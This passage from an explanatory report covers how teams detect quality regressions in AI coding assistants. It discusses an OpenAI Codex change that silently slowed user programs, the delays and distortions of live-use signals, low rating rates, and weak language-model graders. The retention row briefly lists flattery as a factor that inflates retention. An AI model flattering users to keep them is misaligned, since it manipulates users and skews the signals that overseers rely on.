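Some of OpenAI's negative results are stronger evidence than others. Engineers compared the exact tokens that versions of the software spanning several months had sent to the model. They found only two extra line breaks near the tool description, which further analysis suggested were harmless. This comparison has no sampling noise, so it is good evidence that nothing else had changed in the requests they compared. The evaluations are harder to interpret because OpenAI does not report the number of trials or the smallest drop in performance the evaluations could have detected.

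Starting with version 0.43, which OpenAI released on October 1, 2025, Codex removed certain environment variables that tell programs where to find shared software libraries. On some computers, programs that Codex started could no longer find the fast versions of mathematical libraries or use the graphics chip, so they ran slowly without reporting an error. An outside user, johnzfitch, traced the cause in January 2026. In the benchmark reported in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71. In the message accompanying its *fix*, OpenAI confirmed that removing the variables could cause significant slowdowns.

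OpenAI had evaluated the versions just before and after this change and found that they performed equally well. That result may well have been correct for the machines OpenAI used, but it did not apply to users with other setups. During its investigation, OpenAI also found that Codex retried some tasks with increasingly long time limits, which it attributed to the model's persistence. Slow libraries may have contributed, but nobody has established this. A team that tests several versions should therefore test them on the setups of users who complain, too.

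### Signals from live use

Both companies had to combine tests with evidence from real conversations. The main signals differ in how quickly they arrive, what distorts them and how much private information they require.

| Signal | Typical delay | Main distortion | Private data required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | Minutes | Wrong work often causes no error | Error type, tool and version, but no conversation text |
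| Retries and rephrased requests | Minutes to hours | A user may just want another version | Message text, or a measure of similarity |
| Complaints and ratings | Hours to weeks | Few people respond, often about severe problems | A rating alone, or a transcript with consent |
| Graded transcripts | Days | Graders miss some bad answers | Full conversations |
| Retention | Hours to weeks | Prices, rivals and flattery also affect it | A user identifier |

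Cursor, which makes a coding tool, treats every unknown tool error as a bug and sends an alert when the rate for any tool passes a fixed limit. Other errors are normal, such as an attempt to read a file that does not exist. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) explains that Cursor calculates a separate baseline of these errors for each tool and model, because models make mistakes at different rates. Cursor judges the agent's work by measuring how much of its code remains in a project after set periods. This takes longer, and users may also delete good code because their plans have changed.

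Few users rate answers. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found only 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, but 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. If dislikes occur in 0.16% of sessions and a fault doubles that rate, a team needs about 15,000 sessions each from before and after the fault began to detect the increase with 80% power. A shop with 500 conversations a day would take a month to collect the second set.

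Repeated requests are much more common but harder to interpret. The researchers found possible repeats by measuring the similarity between messages, then checked them with a language model. All the data came from users who had agreed to share their logs and who may behave differently from other users.

Ratings also depend on when people give them and what they are using the model for. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a chat model in live use, found that users often don't give a thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question, but do give one at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied widely between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. If more users start generating images, the average rating can change even if the model stays the same.

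A team can have a language model grade conversations, but such graders often miss what annoyed the user. In a test on 1,000 well-received and 1,000 poorly received answers, the best of 26 general models, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified 89% of the good answers but only 62% of the bad ones. With those error rates, a 10-point fall in the share of good answers would appear as a fall of about 5 points. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports that when a model fixed a fault only because a user had pointed it out, model graders frequently preferred an answer that still contained the fault.

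Random samples can also miss a rare fault. If 0.8% of conversations are affected, a sample of 200 has a 20% chance of containing none of them. A team can find faults faster by adding conversations with complaints, retries or tool errors, but it should calculate its average success rate from the random sample alone. Anthropic recommends sorting through user feedback constantly and reading a sample of transcripts every week.

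Privacy rules limit this work. During the 2025 investigation, Anthropic's controls restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that Claude Code's satisfaction survey records only a rating. Claude Code may then separately ask for permission to upload the transcript, but not in organisations that have arranged for Anthropic to retain no data. Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days, so if a fault goes unnoticed for five weeks, conversations from its first days may be gone. Operational metrics are also off by default for customers who use Claude Code through Bedrock or Vertex AI, so Anthropic would have less data on a fault confined to those platforms.

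The shop can reduce the problem by storing the time, platform, software version and error codes of every conversation separately from its text. It can then delete the text on schedule and still compare groups of conversations months later.
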